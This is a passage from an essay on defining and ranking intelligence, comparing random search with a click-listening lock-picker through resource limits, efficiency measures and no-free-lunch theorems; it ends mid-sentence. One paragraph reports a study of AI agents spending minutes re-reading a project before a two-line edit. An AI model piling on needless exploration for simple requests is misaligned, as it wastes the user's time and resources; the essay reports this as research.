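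Still, Hansson and Mayer are partly right. An agent that doesn't mind waiting has no reason to make its first attempt today, because starting tomorrow would be just as good, and the same will be true tomorrow. If it puts off the search every day, it never opens the lock, even though no single day's delay made the outcome any worse. It can avoid this by adopting a rule, such as trying one code a day, but its preferences give it no reason to start following the rule now. Random search on an unlimited task therefore works only for an agent that searches without such a reason.

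### How soon physical limits bind

If someone really would welcome an answer whenever it came, the task has no resource limit, but whoever or whatever carries out the search still has limited resources. The table shows average waits for locks with more dials, using a year of 365.25 days.

| Dials | Random search, one attempt a second | Random search, a billion attempts a second | Listener, one attempt a second |
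|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.6 days | 0.001 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 9 | 32 years | 1 second | 50 seconds |
| 12 | 32,000 years | 17 minutes | 66 seconds |
| 15 | 32 million years | 11.6 days | 83 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 trillion years | 3,200 years | 110 seconds |

At one attempt a second, opening the twenty-dial lock takes about 230 times the age of the universe. Each extra dial multiplies the wait by ten, so a searcher a billion times faster could open a lock with only nine more dials in the same time.

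Woodcock and Falletta's *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* makes the same kind of calculation for typing monkeys. It assumes a constant population of 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly the present number, each pressing one key a second on a 30-key keyboard until the universe runs down in 10¹⁰⁰ years. A single chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in a working life of just over 30 years. Its chance of typing "I chimp, therefore I am" in that time is about 1 in 10²⁵, although the whole population would almost certainly type it before the universe runs down. Shakespeare's complete works would take about 10^7,448,366 keystrokes, and the chance that the chimpanzees ever type them is about 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254.

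The chance of success drops very suddenly somewhere between the length of a short sentence and that of the complete works. Under the same assumptions, the chimpanzees have about a 97% chance of typing a given line of 76 characters before the heat death of the universe, but only about a 1 in 230,000 chance of typing a given line of 80 characters.

Woodcock and Falletta reject the usual claim about endlessly typing monkeys as misleading in a finite universe, but they don't dispute the mathematics behind it. Their figures are for one exact text. If any good play counted, the chimpanzees would have many more ways to succeed, though nobody knows how many.

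Physics also limits how fast equipment can run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Changing a bit from one state to another in a given time takes a minimum amount of energy, so a computer's energy limits its speed. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter went into computing, the machine could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor gets less energy and runs more slowly.

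If this machine could draw and check a code in one operation, which is a generous assumption, it would open a 50-dial lock in about a fifth of a second on average. A 60-dial lock would take it 58 years, and a 70-dial lock about 580 billion years. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extended the calculation to the whole universe and found that it can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Random search on a 120-dial lock would need about that many on average, while the listener would open the lock in 11 minutes.

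All of this counts against premise 3, that random search reaches a satisfactory decision with probability one. The premise is true of a searcher that can run forever, but a real searcher will almost certainly fail if the task is large enough. The task itself still has no resource limit, because an answer after a trillion years would meet the standard.

### The best candidates

Some tasks come much closer to having no resource limit. The simplest are those with very few possible decisions. For example, a hotel porter may have ten unlabelled keys, one of which opens a linen cupboard. If each attempt takes five seconds, random search opens the cupboard in 50 seconds on average. Time still matters here, but too little to affect the choice of method, so random search is adequate. *Intelligence under restriction*, a section of Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes the resources in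 such cases as finite but sufficient for the goal.

The extra time that random search takes matters again when the porter has to do the job often. Opening two hundred cupboards a day, each with its own ring of ten keys, would take 2 hours and 47 minutes by random search and 17 minutes with labelled keys.

Software tasks also use resources that the request doesn't mention. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe a one-sentence request to replace an icon on a web page with another that the project already contains. An AI agent may spend several minutes re-reading the project before it changes two lines. The edit is correct, but Yin and Feng also count the time, text processed, tools used and files opened. They used a simulator to test several ways of working, on 121 edits. An agent that started with a minimal plan, and looked further only if a check failed,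 completed every edit. The strongest of the more cautious methods did too, but the minimal approach used 85% fewer resources.

An open mathematical question is a better candidate for a task with no resource limit, provided that a computer can check proofs. A proof is equally valid however long it took to find. Hansson and Mayer use theorem proving as their example of a task where any solution is good enough, but they still describe the aim of this kind of search as finding any solution while minimising computation time. The limit comes from the mathematicians, who have careers, rivals and other problems to work on, rather than from the standard for a proof. Someone who cared only whether a proof would ever be found would have a task with no resource limit.

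Random search is useless in practice for most such tasks, though. In the search for proofs, the best example of an unlimited task, it succeeds only in principle. If proofs used the chimpanzees' 30 keys, and typing and checking a whole string took one operation, all the operations in the history of the universe would be enough on average to find a proof of about 81 characters, which is shorter than most statements of theorems worth proving. If no proof exists, the search never ends.

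A background job on idle machines seems to take nothing away from other uses, but it still needs electricity. Suppose an office leaves a computer trying random timetables until one suits everybody. If the job draws an extra 100 watts all year, it uses about 880 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $130 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The computer will also wear out. Hansson and Mayer treated memory in one of their experiments as "free, but bounded", meaning that a program could use any amount up to 10 megabytes. Once someone has agreed to pay for the electricity, idle time is also more or less free up to a limit.

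How much a resource limit matters depends on the task. A machine that makes a billion attempts a second for five years will almost certainly open a 16-dial lock, but it has only a 15% chance with 18 dials and 0.2% with 20. When random search is likely to succeed within the limit, it may even be the sensible choice, because a programmer can write it in minutes and saving $130 of electricity wouldn't justify spending a week on a cleverer method. The task still has a resource limit, and random search is adequate because it fits within that limit.

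### Whether rarity matters

A defender of the original argument can accept all of this and reply that it describes only the actual world. As Block argued about his lookup table, a counterexample to a claim about the nature of intelligence only has to be logically possible. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) makes the same point about a machine that stores every answer a particular person would give in a Turing test. By the same reasoning, one imaginary task with no resource limit is enough to test whether success is sufficient for intelligence.

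A memorising machine is logically possible even if physics prevents one from holding a long conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber lowered his earlier estimate of how long such a machine could last in conversation by including the time needed to move information around. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the new limit at a few seconds. Block had already suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the machine's whole lookup table could fit inside a head.

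Many definitions of intelligence were never meant to cover every logically possible case. In *Working Definition*, Wang adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four requirements for turning an everyday concept into a scientific one. The new concept should apply in most cases where people have used the old one, and it should be exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements permit. Carnap allowed considerable differences from the old usage. A definition that produces strange results only for tasks nobody ever faces could meet all four requirements. Thórisson compares a working definition to a searchlight that directs researchers to the key aspects of something they don't yet understand.

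We also have some reason to distrust verdicts about very remote cases. Meier (2022), *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, opens with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's doubt that words have any logical force beyond what past needs have given them. People have never needed a word for the abilities of a searcher with a trillion years to spare, so their sense that it is or isn't intelligent may be worth little. Meier's own argument covers only personal identity, where philosophers imagine brain transplants and teleportation, and it exempts thought experiments that rest on well-known facts. The doubts apply to locks that would take longer to open than the universe will last, but not to the six-dial lock, which a patient person with a free fortnight could probably open.

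Block anticipated an answer of this kind. He agreed that someone might offer a behavioural definition as a useful tool for psychology, and that one odd counterexample would then matter less, but he said that nobody had given a reason to think the tool would be useful. The answer is also compatible with more than one definition. If unlimited tasks hardly ever occur, Wang can keep resource limits in his definition, and Legg and Hutter can leave them out of theirs and let the environment supply them. Someone choosing a definition for research can accept that, but it won't satisfy anyone who, like Block, wants to know what intelligence is.

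## How to rank an efficient agent above random search

Someone can accept that random search is intelligent at opening the lock and still think that the listener is more intelligent. But a good rule for ranking them is hard to find. Ranking by success alone gives a tie when attempts are unlimited, and some natural ways of counting the resources used rank a lazy guesser above an expert.

### Success before cost

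The simplest rule looks at cost only to break ties:

1. Work out each agent's probability of reaching a satisfactory decision.
2. Rank the agent with the higher probability first.
3. If the probabilities are equal, rank the agent with the lower average cost first.

With unlimited attempts, random search and the listener both open the lock with probability one. The listener takes 33 attempts on average and random search takes a million, so the listener ranks first. Under this rule, an efficient agent that fails still ranks below an inefficient one that succeeds, and a success counts however many attempts it takes. Bounded optimality instead subtracts a penalty for the resources used from the value of success.

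One objection is that a task with no resource limit gives no reason to prefer 33 attempts to a million. The task requires only that the door be opened, and both agents open it. Anyone who prefers the agent that needs fewer attempts seems to be adding a penalty for extra attempts, which the task left out.

A defender can reply that the standard applies to decisions, while the ranking applies to agents. If two students get full marks in an exam, their marks give no reason to rank one above the other, but their teacher may have other reasons. This reply allows a ranking but doesn't show that it should depend on the resources each agent uses, since the teacher could also break the tie by handwriting.

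A better reply is that the listener would still succeed if attempts were limited. If the lock allowed only 60 attempts, the listener would certainly open it and random search would almost certainly fail. Needing few attempts on the unlimited lock is therefore evidence of what the agent could do on other locks. Legg and Hutter could accept this reply without adding resources to their definition, because they already judge an agent by its success across many environments.

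The defender can also say that an agent that needs fewer attempts has more left for other tasks. The listener can open about 30,000 locks in the million attempts that random search needs for one. This is probably the main reason people value efficiency in practice, but it fits badly with a task that has no resource limit. A reader commenting on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a 2008 blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defined a resource as something that can serve several goals but is gone once it is used for one of them. If attempts never run out, they aren't a resource in this sense, and random search will open all 30,000 locks too. If they do run out, using them on this lock leaves fewer for others, so the task has a resource limit after all. The reader concluded that efficiency matters for intermediate goals but never for an agent's ultimate goal.

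The rule also has a weakness, because a tiny difference in success outweighs any difference in the number of attempts. Suppose the listener mishears a click on one lock in a million and gives up on that lock after 60 attempts. Random search then ranks first, even though it takes 30,000 times as long. The listener can fix this by trying random codes whenever listening fails. It then succeeds with probability one, and its average rises only from 33 attempts to about 34. Any efficient agent with a reliable checker can fall back on random search in the same way, so where random search would succeed, the agent need never rank below it for lack of a guarantee.

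Ranking agents by average wait can also fail to break a tie. On the lock whose number of dials depends on coin tosses, random search and exhaustive search both succeed with probability one, but both have an infinite average wait. They therefore rank equally, even though exhaustive search avoids repeating codes.

### Budget curves

A budget curve plots an agent's probability of success within each possible budget, which avoids the problem with averages. On the six-dial lock, random search's chance of success within b attempts is very close to b in a million when b is small.

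The listener's curve comes from counting clicks. To open the lock within b attempts, the listener must hear all six clicks in those attempts. Each choice of which six attempts click corresponds to exactly one code. There are C(b,6) ways to choose six of the b attempts, so the listener's chance of opening the lock is C(b,6) in a million. This holds for b from 6 to 15. For larger b, some choices would put more than ten attempts on one dial, so one has to subtract them.

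The last column of the table shows the faster listener, who can tell which dial has clicked and so turns all six at once. This listener succeeds within b attempts if each dial's correct digit is among the first b positions tried, which has a chance of b⁶ in a million for b up to 10.

| Attempts allowed | Random search, chances in a million | Listener, chances in a million | Faster listener, chances in a million |
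|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 46,656 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 117,649 |
| 10 | 10 | 210 | 1,000,000 |
| 15 | 15 | 5,005 | 1,000,000 |
| 33 | 33 | 527,626 | 1,000,000 |
| 60 | 60 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 632,121 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With 60 attempts, the listener is certain to open the lock, while random search has a 0.006% chance. The gap then closes slowly and is still about one percentage point after 4.6 million attempts. Random search never fully catches up at any finite budget. Calling the two agents equal on an unlimited task is therefore correct in the limit, but it ignores how much they differ at finite budgets.

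The curves also cross, and random search does better with fewer than seven attempts. With exactly seven, the listener's probability of success is higher by about two in a hundred billion, because random search might repeat a code.

Because the curves cross, neither agent dominates the other across all budgets. Dominance gives only a partial order, so it ranks some pairs of agents and leaves others unranked. On this lock, exhaustive search dominates random search because it never repeats a guess, which makes its chance of success exactly b in a million. The faster listener dominates all the others, so the crossing comes from the ordinary listener's routine, which can't open the door in its first five attempts, and not from listening in general.

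When curves cross, ranking the agents requires deciding how much each budget matters. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, studied this choice for algorithms that always return the right answer but take different amounts of time. Their scores depend on how fast a solution loses value over time and how likely the user is to stop the run at each moment. They reject choosing the algorithm with the lowest average running time, because that average depends on exactly how slow an algorithm is on bad inputs, whereas in practice people abandon a run that takes too long.

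To apply this approach to the six-dial lock, suppose the number of attempts allowed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 60. The listener then opens the lock 47% of the time and random search 0.003% of the time. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, random search does better, with a chance of 3.5 in a million against the listener's one in six million. But if the searcher gets either 6 attempts or 60, the listener does better as long as the chance of getting 60 is more than about one in 200,000. The partial order does not rank the two agents, but almost anyone who had to choose would choose the listener.

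Graham and colleagues also deal with users who can't say exactly when they would stop a run. They use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the distribution of stopping times that adds the fewest assumptions to what the user has said. A user who would never stop a run, and for whom a solution never loses value, gives every algorithm in their study the same score, so ranking agents on an unlimited task by this method still requires imagining a limit.

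### Optimisation power in bits

Another approach is to ask how hard it would be to get an equally good result by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring an agent's "optimisation power" in this way. The calculation in *Optimization* has four steps when the outcomes are countable:

1. Count all the possible outcomes.
2. Count the outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got.
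3. Divide the first number by the second.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm, which gives the answer in bits.

One code in a million opens the lock, so opening the door scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Each additional bit means the agent hit a target half as large. Random search, exhaustive search and the listener all score 19.9 bits because all three open the door. An agent that leaves the door shut scores zero, since every outcome is at least as good as that.

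In a comment on the post, Tim Tyler objected that if one ignores the time, the resources and the number of options tried, the best algorithm "is usually an exhaustive search". Exhaustive search only ties on the six-dial lock, but it wins in other cases. Suppose each of the million codes releases a different sum of money. A searcher that tries them all and takes the largest sum scores 19.9 bits. A searcher that stops when it finds any of the thousand largest sums averages about 11.4 bits, however quickly it finds one.

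Participants in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, returned to this objection. One replied that exhaustive search wins only if it has unlimited time. A machine that someone is going to smash in a year scores zero if it is still searching by then. Another answered that somebody still has to specify the limit, because exhaustive search scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The measure can account for this if it is applied to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm. With 60 attempts on the lock, the listener then scores 19.9 bits and random search averages 0.0012. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, though, the two agents tie without a limit.

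Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author, also commented on Yudkowsky's post, but with a different objection. He argued that the size of a target doesn't show how hard it is to find. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to find if the space has a helpful structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space may be almost impossible to find if the space has no such structure or a misleading one.

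Locks also show that a higher score in bits doesn't mean a harder search. Opening a lock with a hundred clicking dials scores 332 bits, but someone who listens for the clicks needs only 550 attempts on average. Opening a silent lock with five dials scores only 16.6 bits, yet exhaustive search needs about 50,000 attempts. Another reader suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg replied that listing the options from best to worst would do this, but whoever made the list would already have solved the problem.

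A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's longer post from October 2008, gave a starker example. Only two strings of ten million binary digits have every digit the same, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings of that length play as a pleasant song, so producing one of those scores fewer bits, although writing a song is much harder than repeating a digit.

Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people think of a short program for it without noticing any effort. Someone who could only submit random strings to a checker would find it harder than the song. He was right, but his number of bits reflects how hard a result would be for random search, so it can't distinguish random search from any other agent that gets the same result. Legg had already objected, in the comments on the first post, that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware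 could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. He thought only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about averages over all possible tasks, could deny his point about structure.

### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimisation power. In the comments on his first post, he described optimisation power as the ability to shape the world, and intelligence as the efficient use of time, computation, memory, senses and limbs to do so. If someone loses their limbs but still gets what they want, he wrote, they must be very intelligent. He suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

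On the lock, the listener gets 19.9 bits from 33 attempts, or 0.6 bits per attempt, while random search gets 0.00002. Dividing bits by attempts gives the expected ranking here, but it can misrank agents on other tasks because it rewards giving up early. On the lock where each code releases a different sum, the listener still gets 0.6 bits per attempt if the clicks lead to the largest sum. A guesser who dials one random code and settles for its sum averages 1.44 bits from that single attempt, so division ranks the guesser higher.

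The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. It shows how much the output changes when only one input changes. A budget curve is a simple production function, with attempts as the input and the chance of success as the output. A fuller one for the lock would include hearing. With 60 attempts, the ability to hear clicks raises the chance of opening the lock from 0.006% to 100%, but with six attempts, using that ability the way the ordinary listener does lowers the chance.

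Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that rates of change also divide output by resources, just in smaller amounts. He had a point, since these rates don't give a single figure for efficiency either. The listener's first five attempts add nothing to the chance of success, the 33rd adds 5.5 percentage points, and those after the 60th add nothing.

He also doubted that economists could combine different inputs into one total. They usually use market prices, which only leaves the valuation to somebody else. If a mind would give up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or whether the mind is bad at using its processors. Hanson's method can keep the inputs separate, so it doesn't need a total, but it doesn't determine which inputs or features count as intelligence.

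Yudkowsky nevertheless conceded that division was a "very naive method", and gave a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. If each draw took one operation, random search would need about 1.1 trillion operations to get 40 bits, so the first mind does hardly better than guessing. Random search would need about 1.2 trillion trillion operations to get 80 bits, 600 billion times as many as the second mind uses.

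Yudkowsky wanted to keep the judgement that human engineers are more intelligent than natural selection. He argued that if engineers had 3.85 billion years and could run 10⁴⁴ experiments, their products would be far superior to anything in biology. This compares agents with the same resources, so it needs no division. He accepted that he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences" instead of a number for each. Budget curves also give a partial ordering, because comparing two agents at equal resources ranks them clearly only if the advantage doesn't reverse at another budget.

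### Goertzel's measure

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel kept the division but put it inside a formula like Legg and Hutter's. He introduced his measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), and Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restated it. For one goal in one environment, its central part is

V × Σ η(Q) / Q.

V is the agent's expected success at the goal, Q is the amount of resources it uses, and η(Q) is the probability that it uses that amount. The full measure weights each goal and environment and sums the results over the periods that suit each goal.

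If opening the lock is worth 1 whenever it happens and each attempt uses one unit, an agent's score is the average of 1/n, where n is the number of attempts it takes. The listener scores about 0.032. Random search has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on each of its early attempts, so its score is roughly one millionth of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with the terms fading out after a million or so attempts. That gives 0.000014. Exhaustive search has the same score to two significant figures.

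The measure puts the listener about 2,300 times above random search, although random search needs 30,000 times as many attempts on average. The gap is smaller because the measure gives lucky searches so much weight. A search that succeeds on its first attempt adds as much to the average as a million searches that each take a million attempts. One advantage of this weighting is that the measure can rank agents on the coin-toss lock even though the average wait is infinite, because very long searches add almost nothing to the score.

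Goertzel's measure also gives a high score to an agent that tries one random code and stops. If the million sums are evenly spread, that code releases half of the largest sum on average, so the agent scores 0.5. The listener who finds the largest sum still scores 0.032.

For simplicity, Goertzel combines time, memory, energy and other resources into a single number, Q, but one could use energy alone. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), an agent is an algorithm running on particular hardware, and less efficient hardware needs more energy to reach the same intelligence. Random search on an efficient machine could therefore beat listening on an inefficient one, but only if it used less than one 30,000th of the energy per attempt.

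Goertzel also suggests treating low use of time, memory and energy as separate additional goals. One agent would then rank above another only if it did at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. This is dominance again, so it gives another partial order. Random search might stay unranked against the listener because it needs no hearing and no record of which dial comes next.

### Program length and running time

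Division makes cost count in proportion, so halving an agent's running time doubles its score. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo used logarithms instead. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, adapted a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that adds the length of a program, in bits, to the logarithm of its running time:

L + log₂ S.

L is the length of the program, and S is the average number of steps it takes on the task. The sum L + log₂ S represents the work of finding the program from scratch. There are about 2ᴸ programs of length L, so running each for S steps takes about 2ᴸ × S steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ S. Hernández-Orallo left out memory because using n bits of it takes at least n steps.

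He used the sum to measure a task's difficulty, which he defined as the smallest sum for any program that performs the task acceptably. He did not use it to evaluate agents, because he thought one needed to know only whether an agent acted properly in time. But the sum can also compare methods, and its result for the lock is surprising.

If each attempt counts as one step, log₂ S is 19.9 for random search and 5.0 for the listener. The listener's method therefore gets the lower sum only if its program is less than 15 bits longer than the program for random search. Fifteen bits is less than two characters of ordinary text, and instructions for responding to clicks would probably need more. Random search may well be the better method by this measure on a single six-dial lock. On a lock with a hundred dials, the listener's program can be 323 bits longer and still get the lower sum. An efficient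 method can more easily save enough time to offset its longer program when the task is larger.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* includes a table of the programs likely to have the lowest totals on various tasks. If only length counts, the best program for sudoku is an exhaustive search, and the best program for adding two numbers counts upwards one at a time. If running time counts too, more efficient methods replace both. One task in the table closely resembles the clicking lock. The agent has to find a sequence of actions and gets a reward for each correct one before moving on to the next. The best program for this task guesses at random until the reward arrives, whether or not running time counts. On the lock, this means spinning one dial at random until it clicks, which takes 60 attempts on average. Trying the positions in order takes 33, but that saves less than one bit on the logarithmic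 scale, so it lowers the total only if the extra instructions add even less.

Hernández-Orallo's earlier paper, *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), pointed out that a very complex environment can have a very simple acceptable program. For example, the same short random-search program opens a lock whose code has no pattern and one whose code is 000000.

### Knowledge that an agent already has

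A person who knows the code opens the lock in one attempt. Whether this person should rank above the listener depends on whether the ranking counts the resources used to learn the code. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined somebody telling the village idiot the password to a huge abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have more optimisation power than Einstein, but would be no more intelligent than before.

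| | Bits per attempt | Goertzel's score | log₂ of attempts, plus additions to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.00002 | 0.000014 | 19.9 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.00004 | 0.000014 | 18.9, plus a counter |
| Listener | 0.6 | 0.032 | 5.0, plus instructions for listening |
| Person who knows the code | 19.9 | 1 | 0, plus 19.9 for the stored code |

Success before cost, bits per attempt and Goertzel's measure all rank the person who knows the code highest. Goertzel's measure counts only the resources an agent uses while pursuing the goal, so it leaves out any used for earlier learning. A budget curve leaves them out too, so this person's curve starts at 100%.

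Levin's sum counts knowledge as part of the program's length. Storing a code adds about 20 bits to the program and subtracts the same amount from the logarithm of the number of attempts, so knowing the code gives no advantage over random search. This seems right for a single lock, because someone had to find the code or pass it on. The listener's knowledge also adds only the length of the instructions, however long people took to work out what the clicks meant.

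Other researchers penalise a system for what went into its learning. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposes a score, the g-index, that falls as a system uses more data and computing power in training, and rises with its performance on tasks that require more generalisation. Chollet's formula similarly counts built-in knowledge and experience against a system. Yudkowsky suggested a related measure as an alternative to dividing by resources: how much earlier optimisation it took to produce a system that could get the same result with equal or fewer resources.

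Counting the resources that went into making an agent requires deciding how far back to count. The listener's ears are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If all of that counted, random search would win on any lock that anyone is likely to meet. Yudkowsky dealt with a similar problem in the case of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers built it once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. He argued that one should compare the champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, and Deep Blue's programmers with natural selection, which produced Kasparov's brain.

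Another answer is to divide the attempts used to gain knowledge among all the tasks that it helps with. Suppose someone spent ten million attempts on other locks before working out what the clicks meant. If all of those attempts are counted against one six-dial lock, random search needs only about a tenth as many. Over ten such locks the two methods need about the same number, and from the eleventh onwards the listener has used fewer. The attempts used to find one lock's code can't be divided like this, because the code helps only with that lock.

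Averaging a program's computation over too many attempts can hide an inefficient search. Hernández-Orallo considered a program that tries every possible program on a task, then uses the best one for all later attempts. Over infinitely many attempts, the average computation spent on the search falls to zero, so the program appears efficient. He therefore preferred to measure difficulty over a finite number of attempts, though the result then depends on the number chosen. If it is very small, a program that spends time investigating the task does badly. If it is very large, almost any amount of early searching adds little to the average.

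## Whether efficient agents beat random search across tasks

On a lock that clicks, an agent that listens beats random search by most measures. But on some other tasks, a clever method may do worse than random search. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that these gains and losses cancel exactly when averaged over all possible tasks, so no search method does better on average than random search that never repeats a guess.

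### Twelve small locks

A lock with two dials, each set to 0 or 1, is enough to prove a case of the theorem. It has four possible codes. After each attempt, the lock clicks once for each correct digit. The right code gives two clicks and opens the door, the code with both digits wrong gives none, and the other two give one each.

A listener starts with 00. If there are no clicks, the code must be 11. If there is one click, the code is 01 or 10, and the listener tries 01 first. Over the four possible codes, the listener needs two attempts on average. Someone who tries the codes in random order without repeats needs 2.5.

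Now suppose that the click counts 0, 1, 1 and 2 can belong to the four codes in any arrangement, and that two clicks still mean an open door. Only four of the 12 possible arrangements are genuine clicking locks. Looking for the code that opens the door is then like shuffling four cards marked 0, 1, 1 and 2, laying them face down and looking for the 2. Until the 2 turns up, each hidden card is equally likely to be it, whatever the other cards have shown. The 2 is therefore equally likely to turn up first, second, third or fourth, so no rule for choosing cards can improve on an average of 2.5 cards.

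| Locks | Number | Listener's average attempts | Random order, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Scrambled | 8 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| All | 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The full theorem covers any finite set of options with any finite set of possible results. It assumes that every assignment of results to options is equally likely, so the results seen so far don't help predict the results of untried options. Performance depends only on the results of a method's distinct attempts, so repeated attempts and computing time don't count.

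Plain random search can repeat itself, so it does worse than the theorem's baseline. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of attempts for any method that never repeats. With N options, of which n are good enough, it is

(N + 1) / (n + 1).

A random search that never repeats a code needs an average of 500,000.5 tries to open the six-dial lock, about half of what plain random search needs. If ten codes opened the lock, the averages would be about 90,909 tries without repeats and 100,000 for plain random search, so avoiding repeats would save much less.

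With unlimited attempts, every search method that avoids repeats solves every finite task that has a solution, so we don't need the no free lunch theorem to show that these methods tie on each individual task.

### Which tasks belong in the average

The usual reply to the no free lunch theorem is that real tasks have structure. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) quotes Hutter, who calls the theorem a "myth" with little practical importance because people rarely need to find the highest point of a function that is pure noise. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) adds that restricting the class of problems introduces structure that some methods can exploit.

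Igel and Toussaint show that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely tasks exactly when the set is "closed under permutation", which means that rearranging a task's results among the options always gives a task in the set. The 12 small locks meet this condition, but the four genuine ones don't. Of all the sets of tasks that can be made from four codes and three possible click counts, fewer than one in 10¹⁹ meet it.

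That fraction doesn't settle the matter, because the tasks people face could belong to one of the rare sets. Igel and Toussaint therefore looked at problems where neighbouring options give similar results, as they do in most practical problems. They proved that a set of tasks is not closed under permutation if it limits the difference between neighbours to less than the full range of results. On the small lock, suppose turning one dial can change the number of clicks by at most one. That rule excludes all eight scrambled locks and keeps the four genuine ones. The no-free-lunch theorem also fails for functions on the real numbers, except in what *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) calls "a few extreme cases".

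Wolpert and Macready argued that even if real tasks have structure, this alone doesn't justify any particular method, because the searcher has to know what the structure is and choose a method that fits it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) extended the argument to distributions of tasks. If one method beats another on some distributions, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

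Machine learning researchers often compare several learning methods on data held back from training and keep the one that did best. Wolpert notes that keeping the worst one would work equally well on average over all possible problems. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist choosing the worst, but points out that preferring the best rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to formalise.

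In practice, a very weak assumption can be enough. Someone who doubts that the six-dial lock's clicks mean anything can still follow them for up to 60 attempts, skipping any code already tried, then try the remaining codes in random order. If the clicks are meaningless, this takes no more attempts on average than random search without repeats, because every order of codes without repeats has the same average. If the clicks are meaningful, it saves nearly 500,000 attempts. Following the clicks is therefore worthwhile if there is any chance that they are meaningful.

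Wolpert could rightly reply that this too is an assumption about which locks exist. The theorem's average also includes locks with misleading clicks, such as some of the scrambled ones, and the listener's losses on those cancel its gains. Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption by giving simple environments more weight in their formula. Ranking the listener above random search across tasks therefore requires an assumption about which tasks agents meet, but almost any assumption based on experience supports that ranking.

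### How much search a piece of knowledge can save

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't quantify how much a particular piece of knowledge helps with a particular task. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves a limit on this help for one kind of task, finding a short program that generates a given sequence. The limit applies to methods that learn about a candidate program only from its score, which is how much of the sequence it reproduces.

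The difficulty depends on what Silva calls the coupling width, the largest number of parts of the program that must all change together before the score moves. If κ parts are coupled, each part has d possible settings and only one combination improves the score, then a search must in the worst case score at least

(d − 1)^κ

candidates. On a silent six-dial lock with every digit wrong, nothing happens until all six digits are right. The coupling width is six, and the worst case is 9⁶ = 531,441 attempts. On a clicking lock the width is one, because each dial gives its own signal.

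In one of Silva's examples, a program has unknown parts with two settings each. With 12 parts, the best possible search has to score an average of seven candidates if the score responds to each part separately, 15 if the parts are coupled in threes, 64 if they are coupled in sixes, and about 2,049 if all 12 are coupled.

A searcher can sometimes restate a problem so that fewer of its parts depend on each other. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure added this way removes at most one bit of search, so it can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. One condition is that the score shows only whether a candidate reproduces the sequence exactly. Silva calls the result a conservation law, because the structure and the remaining search, both measured in bits, add up to at least roughly the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Similarly, if a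 lock gives no feedback on partly correct codes, learning one digit of its code removes 3.3 bits of search. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns an average over tasks, Silva's law applies to each task separately.

An agent can search faster by using information other than the score. Silva's system works out parts of a program directly from the sequence, which is much faster but finds only the kinds of program it can build. It recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, many of which were duplicates. Silva also proves that every fast method must miss some short programs if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Random search over all programs could in principle find them all, but it could take longer than the universe will last.

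### Comparing organisms with a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn the comparison with blind search into a measure of intelligence. They define an agent's search efficiency as

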